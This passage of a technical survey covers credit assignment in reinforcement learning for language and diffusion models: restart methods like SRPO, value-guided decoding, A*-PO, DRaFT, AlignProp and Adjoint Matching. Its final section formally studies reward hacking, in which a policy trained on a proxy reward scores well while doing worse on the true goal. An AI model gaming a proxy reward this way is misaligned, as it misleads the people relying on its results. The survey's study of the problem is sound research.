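Their analysis builds on conservative policy iteration, which Sham Kakade and John Langford introduced in 2002. The algorithm estimates the best action in each state, then follows it with a small probability α and the old policy otherwise. Let A be the average advantage of these best actions over the states that the old policy visits, H the number of steps, and R_max the largest reward per step. The expected return then increases by at least

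αH · A − ½ α²H³ · R_max.

The first term is the gain from better choices. The second accounts for new choices leading to different states, where the estimates may not hold. The best α is A/(H²R_max), which guarantees an improvement of A²/(2HR_max).

Suppose only a fraction p of the visited states are improvable, meaning that some action there has an advantage of at least τ. The average A may then be as small as pτ. In that case, the guaranteed improvement is proportional to p²τ², and measuring such a small average takes on the order of 1/(pτ)² samples.

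Now suppose an oracle identifies the improvable states, and the algorithm takes samples and changes the policy only there. The average advantage in those states, A_imp, is at least τ, and the guarantee becomes

αHp · A_imp − α²H³p · R_max.

Both terms contain p, so the best α no longer depends on p. The guaranteed improvement is proportional to pτ², and the number of samples to 1/τ². The oracle therefore reduces the number of samples by a factor of 1/p² and increases the guaranteed improvement by a factor of 1/p. For p = 0.1, ignoring constants, that means one hundredth as many samples and ten times the guaranteed improvement. With the constants in the theorem, the guaranteed improvement is five times as large.

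The theorem compares guarantees for a single update. Its sample count excludes queries to the oracle, which number about 1/p for each improvable state. The sample count also grows with the number of possible actions, which is extremely large if an action is a whole reasoning step. The theorem helps explain why the choice of restarting point matters, but a developer can't use it to decide how many continuations to run.

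Samanta and colleagues turn the two versions into training methods. Both generate four responses from the prompt, as GRPO does, and four continuations from a point in a failed response. They calculate advantages separately within each group of four and do not update on the beginning that the continuations share. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks the restart point at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) replaces the oracle with the model, which receives its failed response as a numbered list of steps and must identify the first wrong one. Generation restarts just before that step. A robot could reach a random state by stopping at a random time, but SRPO needs resets because it looks for the error only after the response has failed.

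The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B on 400 olympiad mathematics problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO had the best result on seven benchmarks for Qwen2.5-14B and on six for OLMo-3-7B. The table gives percentage accuracy on four of the benchmarks, averaged over three training runs.

| | Qwen: GRPO | Qwen: RRPO | Qwen: SRPO | OLMo: GRPO | OLMo: RRPO | OLMo: SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
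| StrategyQA | 69.5 | 69.6 | 74.9 | 62.0 | 68.1 | 66.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.1 | 77.7 | 80.6 | 72.3 | 56.9 | 74.8 |
| Materials science | 29.4 | 37.5 | 39.3 | 51.3 | 37.9 | 55.9 |
| Physics | 26.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 | 42.3 | 33.9 | 54.5 |

Random restarts did not help consistently, so the choice of restarting point seems to matter more than restarting itself. But the results varied a lot between runs. GRPO's CommonsenseQA score for Qwen had a standard deviation of almost 17 points, compared with 1 for SRPO. No method improved the Qwen model on olympiad problems, even though it had trained on similar ones. It scored 26.0% before training, 25.0% after GRPO and 25.5% after SRPO, so it is unclear how much of the gain elsewhere reflects better reasoning.

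On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SRPO reached the same success rate as GRPO and RRPO two to three times faster and ended with a higher one. The evaluation used the training problems with different tests. Samanta and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 locate the first error in failed programs. About half of SRPO's restarts came at or before that error, and at least one of the four continuations then succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when SRPO restarted after the error and left it in the text.

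Restarting in the right place is not enough if the model has almost no chance of finding a better step. Yang, Bai and colleagues tested this on 334 mathematics problems that a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. Starting from the problem, the model succeeded in 0.098% of new attempts. Starting just before its first error, it succeeded in 0.073%, so the correct beginning was no help. Adding a one-step correction raised the rate to 1.56%. The same model had written these corrections using a reference solution. The corrections it wrote without one raised the rate to only 0.17%.

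Yang, Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on such corrections before RL, and its accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, rose by almost 14 percentage points. The reference solutions provided information that restarts could not have produced with a reasonable amount of compute.

### Learning optimal values from the base model

V changes with the policy, so VinePPO has to measure it again after every update. The soft value V* stays fixed throughout training, and developers can estimate it from the base model's continuations.

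Q♯, the algorithm with which Zhou and colleagues guide the base model's choice of tokens, uses a second, usually much smaller, model as its value network. In each round, the algorithm:

1. picks a random switching point in the response;
2. writes the text up to that point with the base model guided by the current value network;
3. lets the unguided base model finish the response, and records the reward;
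4. trains the value network to predict that reward from each partial response after the switch.

Q♯ trains a network to predict the whole distribution of rewards, which for right-or-wrong answers is just the probability of being correct. At each token, it multiplies the base model's probability by the average of exp(reward/β) under this distribution and rescales. During training, the guided model writes the beginning of each response and the base model takes over partway through, so Q♯ never needs to return to an earlier state. The guided model goes first because its text will gradually differ from the base model's, and the network has to be accurate on the text the guided model produces.

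A small puzzle called the *star graph* shows what a value network can add. In the puzzle, d paths lead outwards from a central point. The model receives a list of all the connections and must write out the path from the centre to a given goal. Models trained to predict the next token learn a shortcut. They choose the first point at random and then follow the connections to the end of that path, which gives the right answer with probability 1/d, or 20% for five paths.

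Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the shortcut with several methods. REINFORCE and a variant of DPO stayed at an accuracy of 1/d or below on new graphs. Ordinary DPO fell to zero because it lowered the probability of both the preferred and rejected paths. Q♯ reached nearly perfect accuracy.

One attempt in d was correct, so a lack of successful examples can't explain why REINFORCE failed. Zhou and colleagues think a network has difficulty unlearning the shortcut once it has learned it. Q♯ avoids the problem by training a separate network to judge whether a first step leads to the goal. An earlier method that guides the base model by its average reward also solved the puzzle, so success here did not depend on using the soft value. The average reward and the soft value favour the same first step because, after that step, the model follows the path to its end.

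The gains were smaller on mathematics. A value network with 1 billion parameters raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on GSM8K from 69.1% to 78.4%, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%. The method adds computation whenever someone uses the language model, because the value network has to run alongside it.

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, use soft values to train the language model itself. Their method, A*-PO, has two stages. Before training, the base model writes N = 8 responses to every training prompt, and a program estimates the soft value of the prompt:

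V̂*(x) = β₁ log( average of exp(r/β₁) ), with β₁ = 0.5.

During training, the current model writes only one response per prompt, and an optimiser reduces the squared difference between the two sides of

β₂ log( π(y | x) / π_base(y | x) ) = r(y) − V̂*(x), with β₂ = 0.001.

If two of the eight responses to a prompt were correct, V̂* is 0.48. During training, a correct response then has an advantage of 0.52, and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.48. If all eight were wrong, V̂* is 0, so a correct response has an advantage of 1 and a wrong one has an advantage of 0.

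With a single β, the optimal policy would satisfy this equation exactly, but using two values removes that guarantee. Since β₂ is so small, the left side is usually close to zero, so A*-PO's gradient is nearly the score-function gradient used in REINFORCE, with V̂* as a fixed baseline calculated in advance.

The following table compares the resources used to train Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, including both stages of A*-PO, and to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write much longer solutions.

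| | PPO | GRPO | A*-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: training time | 20.5 hours | 20.2 hours | 11.0 hours |
| Qwen2.5-7B: peak share of GPU memory | 93% | 78% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy on MATH500 | 74.4% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| Long solutions: training time | 88 hours | 90 hours | 49 hours |
| Long solutions: average accuracy on four competitions | 21.5% | 21.0% | 21.6% |

A*-PO reached similar accuracy in about half the time. In the Qwen comparison, GRPO generated only two responses per prompt, far fewer than many developers use. A*-PO's first stage also identifies prompts that the base model never solves. Leaving these out shortened the second stage by 28% in one test without lowering accuracy, but it means the model doesn't train on the hardest problems. The theoretical guarantee likewise requires the base model to have some minimum probability of solving every prompt.

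A*-PO estimates one value for each prompt and gives every token in a response the same credit, so it does not locate errors. It is fast because its baseline takes less computation to estimate, whereas VinePPO and SRPO use computation to distinguish between steps.

### The cost of extra continuations

Yang, Bai and colleagues consider that running several continuations from every step of a long solution takes too much computation to be practical. With VinePPO's default setting, a solution of 100 steps would need 900 continuations. Several methods need fewer because they measure at fewer points. SPO divides the response into longer segments. PROVER, described in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has a judge compare several attempts and choose one segment that may have been decisive, then runs continuations only from the beginning and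 end of that segment. *ForkGRPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of always writing from left to right. It restarts from a few early points where the model was very uncertain about what to write.

Developers can also train on the continuations instead of discarding them after the measurement. In *MARGE* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the model continues from every intermediate point of one of its own solutions. *MARGE* uses a correct solution for a hard problem and an incorrect one for an easy problem, so that the continuations include both successes and failures. Training this way raised the accuracy of Qwen2-7B-Instruct on MATH by 7.9 percentage points and improved pass@64, which RL training often lowers.

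*LEAF* (2026) generates no extra text. It finds groups of existing GRPO responses that begin with exactly the same tokens, and uses each group's average reward to estimate the value of the shared beginning. This works only up to the point where the responses diverge, so it probably provides little information about the later parts of long solutions.

*GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) also avoids extra responses. It adapts *eligibility traces*, an older RL technique that spreads credit backwards over earlier actions, with less weight on those further back. The method scored 3 to 4.5 percentage points higher than GRPO on average across five mathematics benchmarks, with no noticeable increase in training time. Versions that simply weight tokens by their position in the response also helped, so an improvement over GRPO does not prove that a method has found the steps that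 mattered.

GRPO's success is another reason to doubt that precise credit assignment is worth much computation. Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute this success to the poor quality of PPO's value networks, since removing a network that can hardly rank steps loses little. Their results suggest that accurate credit estimates would outperform both PPO and GRPO.

Zhang's survey gives a further explanation based on length. A single response of up to about 10,000 tokens contains few critical decisions, and the useful signal remains large enough compared with the noise. When a model acts over 100 turns and writes hundreds of thousands of tokens, the survey estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about 100 times worse. The case for measuring individual steps is therefore stronger for long tasks, where the measurements also require the most computation.

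### Tree search during training

A more ambitious use of resets is to train on search results, as AlphaZero does. DeepSeek tried this and reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it was unsuccessful. The researchers prompted the language model to divide its answers into small parts, then searched over these parts with Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero also uses. A pretrained value model guided the search, and the researchers trained both models on the solutions the search found.

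DeepSeek gives two reasons for the failure. Text has exponentially more possible continuations than a chess position, and it is hard to train a value model to judge small parts of an answer. DeepSeek could not reproduce the cycle in which AlphaZero's search and network improve each other, but it found that search guided by a pretrained value model could still improve answers after training.

The second reason is consistent with the finding that PPO's value networks rank steps only slightly better than chance. That reason applies less to VinePPO, SRPO and other methods that estimate values from checked continuations instead of a value model. These methods also explore far fewer branches than a full tree search.

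A few months later, *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) made tree search work in training by replacing the value model with checked answers. It generates several candidates for the next reasoning step and extends them until some reach a final answer. A checker marks each answer right or wrong, and *DeepSearch* passes the result back to the steps that led to it. It then compares all the unfinished branches in the tree and extends the one with the best combination of earlier results, model certainty and depth. If no answer is correct, training uses the wrong solution the model was most confident in.

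A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, the best result for its size at the time. Its training used 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than an approach that continued ordinary RL for longer. This shows that search during training can be worthwhile, at least for a small model on problems with checkable answers.

Wu and colleagues still describe searching on every training example as computationally infeasible. They search only on problems that the model usually solves in fewer than a quarter of its attempts, and they store correct solutions to avoid searching for them again.

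## Credit assignment by differentiating through the sampling process

Restarting from a partial output measures a step's effect by trial. In a diffusion model, a program can also calculate the effect using calculus, because the states are lists of numbers and each denoising step is a smooth function of the image before it. A single backward pass through the steps computes how a small change to any pixel at any step would affect the reward of the finished image.

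### Trajectory optimisation and the adjoint

Engineers use the same calculation, called *trajectory optimisation*, to plan flight paths and robot movements. Suppose the transition rule is xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), where uₜ is the action, and the reward r(x_T) depends on the final state. The planner starts with an initial sequence of actions, simulates the result, and calculates how a small change in each action would affect the reward. It then shifts all the actions slightly in the direction that raises the reward, and repeats.

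The chain rule supplies the responses. Let aₜ be the derivative of the final reward with respect to the state xₜ. At the end, a_T = r′(x_T), and each earlier value follows from the next one:

aₜ = aₜ₊₁ · ∂f/∂xₜ

effect of action uₜ = aₜ₊₁ · ∂f/∂uₜ.

The quantity aₜ that the program carries backwards through the steps is called the *adjoint*. For an image, it is a list with one number per pixel, and ∂f/∂x is a matrix. Suppose each step halves the state and then adds the action. Adding 1 at the last step raises the final state by 1, while adding 1 ten steps earlier raises it by about 0.001. The adjoint includes this factor automatically. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, is the same calculation with layers in place of time steps.

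The calculation needs the derivatives of f, so it needs a known model. A planner with only a learned model can differentiate that instead, but the learned model's derivatives may be wrong even where its predictions are nearly right.

Averaged over the noise still to come, the adjoint is the gradient, at the current state, of the value V(s) that VinePPO estimates by restarting. An advantage compares the values of two states that the process reached, whereas the adjoint predicts the effect of a small change in any direction. Because this prediction is local, it can show that a slightly warmer colour would raise the score, but not that a completely different composition would.

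### Two estimates of the same gradient

Most samplers add random noise at each step, but a program can still differentiate through them if it draws the noise first and treats it as a fixed input. The finished image is then a smooth function of the noise and the network's weights, so the program can differentiate the reward with respect to the weights. The average of this derivative over many draws is the *pathwise gradient* of the expected reward.

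A small example shows how differentiating through sampling compares with the score-function gradient that PPO and GRPO use. A number x starts at 0, and each of two steps adds u plus noise drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the noise terms are ε₁ and ε₂, the final value is x = 2u + ε₁ + ε₂. The reward is −(x − 3)², so the expected reward is −(2u − 3)² − 2, and its derivative at u = 0 is 12.

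The pathwise estimate uses the adjoint, −2(x − 3), which is the same after both steps because neither step rescales x. Since u acts at both steps, the estimate is twice the adjoint, or −4(x − 3). If the draws are 1 and −0.5, then x = 0.5 and the estimate is 10.

The score-function estimate multiplies the reward by the derivative of the log-probability of the two steps, which is ε₁ + ε₂ at u = 0. For the same draws, this gives −6.25 · 0.5, or about −3.1, which has the wrong sign. The method doesn't use the slope of the reward, so it takes many samples to find that larger values of x tend to have higher rewards.

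| Estimator | Average | Variance per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Pathwise | 12 | 32 |
| Score-function | 12 | 786 |
| Score-function, with the mean reward of −11 as baseline | 12 | 368 |

Each variance equals the number of samples needed to reduce the standard error to 1. The baseline roughly halves this number for the score-function gradient, which still needs more than eleven times as many samples as the pathwise gradient.

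The gap in variance widens with the number of pixels. Suppose an image has n such numbers, each with its own u and a target of 3, and the reward is summed over all of them. The pathwise variance for each u stays at 32, because each pixel's adjoint depends only on that pixel's error. The score-function estimate multiplies each pixel's noise by the total reward, so the noise in every other pixel adds to its variance. With the baseline, that variance is 368 + 160(n − 1), which is about 16,000 for 100 pixels and 1.6 million for 10,000.

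### From DDPO to DRaFT and AlignProp

Two early RL methods for large image models nevertheless used the score-function gradient. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* introduced one of them, *denoising diffusion policy optimization* (DDPO), in May 2023. DDPO has two versions. One follows REINFORCE and makes a single update per batch of images. The other corrects for changes in the images' probabilities since sampling and limits each update as PPO does, so it can use a batch several times. Both need only a score for each image. The paper used rewards for small file sizes after JPEG compression, high scores from a network trained on 176,000 human ratings of beauty, and similarity between the prompt and a vision-language model's description of the image.

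DPOK, which another group developed at about the same time, also used a score-function gradient. It added a KL penalty and optimised one reward learned from human preferences. DPOK mostly trained a separate model for each prompt, while DDPO trained on up to 398 prompts at once.

Another method from 2023, ReFL, used the gradient of the reward instead, but differentiated through only one denoising step. Later that year, two groups extended this approach to many steps. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlignProp and credited ReFL and DRaFT as inspiration. Both groups pointed out that many image rewards come from neural networks, whose gradients RL ignores. Clark and colleagues also rewrote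 JPEG compression in a differentiable form and rewarded images that changed little when compressed.

Memory was the main practical obstacle. Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every layer at every denoising step. Prabhudesai and colleagues put the requirement at about 20 GB for one step of Stable Diffusion, and therefore about a terabyte for a chain of 50 steps. Both groups used the same two remedies:

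- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In AlignProp, this meant training 800,000 weights instead of 800 million, which halved the memory to about 500 GB.
- Gradient checkpointing stores only a few intermediate results, such as the noisy image at the start of each step, and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This reduced AlignProp's memory to 15 GB, within reach of a single graphics processor.

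Checkpointing also depends on the known model, because the program must rerun each step from its stored starting point and get the same result.

Both methods were much more efficient than DDPO. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raised the beauty score more than 200 times faster. Prabhudesai and colleagues report that AlignProp needed 25 times less data. AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach a score on a reward trained on human preferences that took DDPO about 23 hours on the same hardware. For animals not in the training prompts, the average beauty score was 5.64 for the base model, 6.82 after DDPO and 8.71 after AlignProp.

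The factors of 200 and 25 come from different set-ups, and both measure how fast a method raises a differentiable proxy. Human judges also preferred the quality of AlignProp's images to DDPO's 82% of the time.

### How far back to differentiate

The adjoint is a product of one factor per step, so it can grow or shrink exponentially with the number of steps. If each step enlarges small differences by 20%, 50 steps enlarge them about 9,100 times. The gradient estimate is still correct on average, but a few samples dominate it.

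Clark and colleagues observed this growth in DRaFT, so they tested a version, DRaFT-K, that differentiates through only the last K steps and treats the image before them as fixed. Performance fell as K rose above 10, and limiting the size of the gradients only partly solved the problem. Differentiating through the final step alone gave the best reward for the compute used.

Training on the last step works, even though the early steps determine most of an image's content, because the same network performs every step. An update based on the last step therefore also changes the earlier ones. When Clark and colleagues applied the trained weights during only part of the sampling process, they found that both early and late steps contributed to the improvement. Another version, DRaFT-LV, adds fresh noise to the finished image a few times, repeats the last step each time, and combines the gradients.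 It learned about twice as fast with roughly 10% more computation.

By contrast, AlignProp obtained a higher average reward by differentiating through 10 steps (3.14) than through one (2.91), and a higher reward still (3.30) by drawing the number of steps at random between 0 and 50 for each update. Prabhudesai and colleagues argue that a short fixed limit biases training towards fine detail, because the early sampling steps set the content. When they differentiated through all the steps in every update, the model came to produce the same image for every prompt within two passes through the training prompts.

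Both groups used versions of Stable Diffusion and the same human-preference reward, so the disagreement probably comes from training settings. Still, it shows that an accurate gradient for a long chain is not always the most useful one.

### Adjoint Matching

DRaFT and AlignProp maximise the reward alone. Developers keep the model close to the base model by stopping early or by scaling down the trained weights, and no formula describes the distribution that results. Adjoint Matching, the method of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, aims at the tilted distribution instead. It treats fine-tuning as *stochastic optimal control*, which means steering a noisy process at the lowest cost. The control u pushes the image at each moment, and the objective is

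E[ r(X₁) − β ∫ ½|u|² dt ],

where time runs from the starting noise X₀ to the finished image X₁.

The bias from the starting noise is visible in the joint distribution of noise and image under the optimal control:

p*(X₀, X₁) = p_base(X₀, X₁) · exp( (r(X₁) − V*(X₀)) / β ).

The tilted distribution would contain only r(X₁). The extra term is the soft value of the starting noise, which the memoryless noise schedule turns into a constant. For the common flow model in which the state at time t is a mixture of (1 − t) parts noise and t parts image, this schedule is

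σ(t)² = 2(1 − t)/t.

The noise level σ is about 4.2 at t = 0.1, 1.4 at t = 0.5 and 0.47 at t = 0.9. It grows without limit as t approaches 0, so the program shifts the formula slightly to avoid dividing by zero. The noise is needed only during training. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that a model fine-tuned with the memoryless schedule can then generate images from the tilted distribution with any schedule, including one that adds no noise.

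The remaining problem is to find the optimal control. It satisfies

u*(x, t) = σ(t) · E[ aₜ | Xₜ = x ] / β,

where aₜ is the adjoint of the reward minus the penalty still to come, and the average is over the optimally controlled process. In the two-step example, let the base model be the process with u = 0, and let β = 4. The base model's final x then has mean 0 and variance 2, and the tilted distribution has mean 1.5. The average adjoint is −2(1.5 − 3) = 3, so the average push per step is 3/4. Two such pushes carry x from 0 to 1.5, as required.

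The formula turns the control problem into regression. The program simulates a path, computes the adjoint along it, and trains the network by least squares to output σaₜ/β at each point. It treats this target as a constant, so the gradient for the weights doesn't have to pass through the chain of steps. With the full adjoint, this gives the same update as ordinary differentiation.

What improves on ordinary differentiation is the *lean adjoint*. A small change in the image at time t affects the outcome in two ways. The base model will process a different image, and the control will respond with different pushes later. Those pushes alter both the reward and the penalty. Under the optimal control these two effects cancel on average, since otherwise a different control would do better. Adjoint Matching therefore leaves them out and carries the adjoint back through the base model alone:

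dã/dt = −ã · ∂b/∂x, starting from ã(1) = ∇r(X₁).

This removes a source of noise and avoids differentiating the fine-tuned network with respect to its input image. The lean adjoint is not the true gradient until training reaches the optimum, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the optimal control is the only stationary point of the average regression loss.

The experiments compared the method with others on a text-to-image flow model, giving each roughly the same training time. The table shows results for images generated without added noise. Text match and human preference are scores from networks that were not used as the training reward, and diversity measures how much images for the same prompt differ.

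| Method | Text match | Human preference | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DRaFT, last step | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT, all 40 steps | 30.1 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Ordinary differentiation of the penalised objective | 29.3 | 19.7 | 53.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, strong penalty | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, weak penalty | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

Adjoint Matching with the weak penalty practically equals one-step DRaFT on human preference, but it keeps more diversity and matches the text slightly better. Part of this advantage must come from the penalty, which DRaFT lacks. The fourth row is a fairer test of the lean adjoint and the regression, because it uses the same objective and the same weak penalty as the last row. In the same time, ordinary differentiation achieved less than a third of Adjoint Matching's gain in human preference.

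### Faster and simpler adjoints

Adjoint Matching still takes a lot of compute, because every update simulates a noisy path of about 40 steps and then runs the base network's derivatives backwards along it. *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (Shin, Shin and colleagues, 2026) avoids both computations by changing the process against which the method measures the control.

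They replace the base model's drift b with a known number D(t) times x. The derivative ∂b/∂x is then just D(t), and the adjoint at any time is the gradient at the finished image multiplied by a factor that depends only on t. Left alone, this simple process would generate formless noise, so the reward needs a correction:

r(x) + β log p_base(x) − β log p_simple(x).

Tilting the simple process by the corrected reward cancels p_simple and gives p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/β), the same target as before. The program can also generate the finished image with a noise-free sampler in 10 steps and then add noise to obtain the intermediate states. Developers can make these changes because the sampling process is a program, whereas a robot's designers cannot replace its physics with a simpler version that has the same optimum.

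On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the shortcut reduced the time for computing adjoints from 34.7 seconds to 0.4 per update, and the memory for that phase from 73.6 GB to 1.6 GB. Training took 16 GPU hours instead of 64 and reached a slightly higher reward. Shortening the original method's path to 10 steps did not speed up training, which then took 80 GPU hours. However, the shortcut's added noise gives the correct intermediate states only once the control is optimal, so Shin and colleagues cannot guarantee that training converges. The method also has to estimate the gradient of log p_base from the base network, and its estimate is biased.

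In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) train with noise-free sampling, which most flow models use to generate images, and add the control directly to the model's velocity. The fine-tuned model does not follow the tilted distribution, but training avoids the very large noise at the start of the memoryless schedule. They also compute the adjoint for only the last few steps and replace the squared penalty on the control with higher powers, which penalize large controls relatively more. The table shows their results on FLUX.2-Klein, a 4-billion-parameter model. Coverage measures how much of the base model's variety remains.

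| Method | Reward | Coverage | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.290 | – | – |
| DRaFT, last step | 0.458 | 0.080 | 24.7 |
| Noise-free adjoint, all 20 steps | 0.382 | 0.262 | 345.5 |
| Noise-free adjoint, last step | 0.413 | 0.376 | 32.2 |
| Noise-free adjoint, last step, sixth power | 0.470 | 0.139 | 32.2 |

The one-step version was ten times faster than the full one and earned a higher reward, consistent with the DRaFT results. Guo and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate over a long backward pass and that the control needs to be strongest near the end. The squared-penalty version keeps far more coverage than DRaFT but earns less reward, so it may just have moved less from the base model. The sixth-power version is better evidence because it beats DRaFT on both coverage and reward.

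### One target, two kinds of estimate

By 2026 there were dozens of such methods, with very different derivations. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that many of them share one form, including DRaFT, Adjoint Matching, DDPO, DPOK and Flow-GRPO. A diffusion network's output is equivalent to a *score*, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Under the optimal policy, the score is

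score of the base model + (slope of the soft value) / β.

Each method trains the network towards an estimate of this sum, and the methods differ mainly in how they estimate the slope. Some use the gradient of the reward, while DDPO and Flow-GRPO multiply the reward by the noise drawn at that step, as the score-function estimate does in the two-step example.

Many gradient methods avoid differentiating through a long chain by predicting the finished image from a noisy one in a single step and taking the reward's gradient there. This estimate can be biased early in sampling, when the prediction is a blurred average of all the images the noise might become, because the reward of an average image can differ greatly from the average reward of those images. Score-function estimates avoid this bias by using the reward of a finished image, but Lee and colleagues find that they become noisier late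 in sampling, when each draw changes the image only slightly.

Early steps matter most for what an image contains, and late steps for how it looks. Lee and colleagues think the bias of gradient methods went unnoticed because researchers had tested them mainly on aesthetic rewards. The original designs did much worse on prompts that also required the right content. Taking the gradient at the finished image and giving early steps more weight made the reward rise substantially faster.

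They also improved a branching GRPO method for flow models, which generates several continuations from the same noisy image. Branching is the diffusion counterpart of restarting from a partial response. By concentrating the branches on early steps, they reached 0.97 on GenEval with an estimated fifth of the original training compute.

### Why GRPO remains in use for flow models

Score-function methods need many more images than gradient methods, which can make an update from one. Flow-GRPO and similar methods typically generate 12 to 24 per prompt, according to Shin and colleagues. Developers still use score-function methods mainly because many rewards have no usable gradient. GenEval counts objects, and counts change in whole steps. A laboratory measurement has no formula to differentiate, and a commercial model that grades images may return only a score.

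One alternative is to train a differentiable substitute for such a reward. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes this approach and notes that networks such as ImageReward already serve as substitutes for human preferences. However, a substitute can predict scores well and still have misleading gradients. PPO's value networks have a similar weakness, since they predict outcomes well but are barely able to rank possible next steps. The score-function gradient uses only the substitute's scores, not its gradients.

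Long sampling chains also make differentiation difficult. Exact gradients through all the steps require a lot of memory and can be unstable, and the usual shortcuts weaken or distort the gradient signal from early steps, which a reward for correct content depends on. GRPO avoids this problem by scoring finished images, but it needs more samples.

It is also simple to implement. The program generates images, scores them and adjusts log-probabilities, much as it would for a language model, and the reward can run on a separate machine. However, Guo and colleagues point out that these methods need careful tuning of the reward scale and KL penalty, and can become unstable when sampling takes many steps.

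### Why tokens block the pathwise gradient

Language models cannot use the pathwise gradient directly, even if the reward model is a differentiable network. Suppose a model chooses between token A, with reward 1, and token B, with reward 0. It picks A with probability p, so the expected reward is p and its derivative with respect to p is 1.

To sample, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks A if the number is below p. As with images, the pathwise method holds this draw fixed. If p is 0.3 and the draw is 0.4, the program picks B, and it still picks B if p rises to 0.31. For almost every draw, a small enough change in p leaves the token the same, so the derivative is 0. Their average is also 0, although the correct answer is 1, because p has an effect only through the rare draws where the choice switches, and differentiation misses those draws.

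The score-function gradient works because probabilities vary smoothly even when tokens are discrete. When the program picks A, the reward is 1 and the derivative of log p is 1/p, so the estimate is 1/p. When it picks B, the reward is 0, so the estimate is 0. Since A occurs with probability p, the estimate averages to 1, which is the derivative of the expected reward p.

A program could instead pass on a blend of token representations, such as 30% of A and 70% of B, which varies smoothly. But the network was trained on real tokens, so its response to a blend may be a poor guide to its response to A or B. For language models, developers therefore have to compare actual alternatives by sampling whole responses or restarting from partway through one.

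## Reward hacking when the reward is the only source of error

A plan can fail because the planner has the wrong transition rule or the wrong reward. In text generation and denoising, the transition rule is exact, but the reward is usually a proxy. A method that is good at finding high-scoring outputs will also find outputs whose scores are higher than they should be.

### Two ways to reverse a ranking

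Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let J_R(π) be the expected return of policy π under the reward R. For a given environment and set of policies, two rewards R and R′ are *hackable* if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R′(π′) > J_R′(π).

If R is the true reward and R′ the proxy, training on R′ could replace a policy π with a policy π′ that is worse under R. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning just the bedroom and kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2.

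*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation in the same way, but keeps the reward fixed and compares two transition rules, T and T′. They are *exploitable* if there are policies with

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

For example, a delivery robot's learned model may predict that a leaf-covered path takes five minutes and the road eight. If the robot slips on the leaves and needs twenty minutes, the model has ranked the two routes in the wrong order. When the planner uses the true rule, T and T′ are identical and the two inequalities contradict each other, so exploitation is impossible.

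The paper also calculates how accurate a learned model must be to prevent serious reversals. Suppose the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, and T and T′ never differ by more than δ in the probability they give to any set of next states. Then the two rules cannot disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε in both directions, provided that the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

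½ · [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ].

For ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 1% allows a horizon of 11 steps, and a horizon of 10,000 steps requires an error of about one in a hundred million. When δ = 0, as in text generation, this limit disappears.

### Why almost any wrong reward is hackable

Suppose the cleaning robot's proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. If each plan is a list of rooms to clean, there are eight plans, and the proxy never reverses the true reward's ranking of any two. Reversals appear once the robot can act at random. If it cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and no other room, the expected value is 0.6 under both rewards. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5, the expected value is 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward.

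Skalse and colleagues prove that this is typical for any set of policies that includes every sufficiently small adjustment to at least one of its members. On such a set, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state, so each reward has a direction in which its return rises fastest. If the two directions differ, some small adjustment to the policy raises one return and lowers the other.

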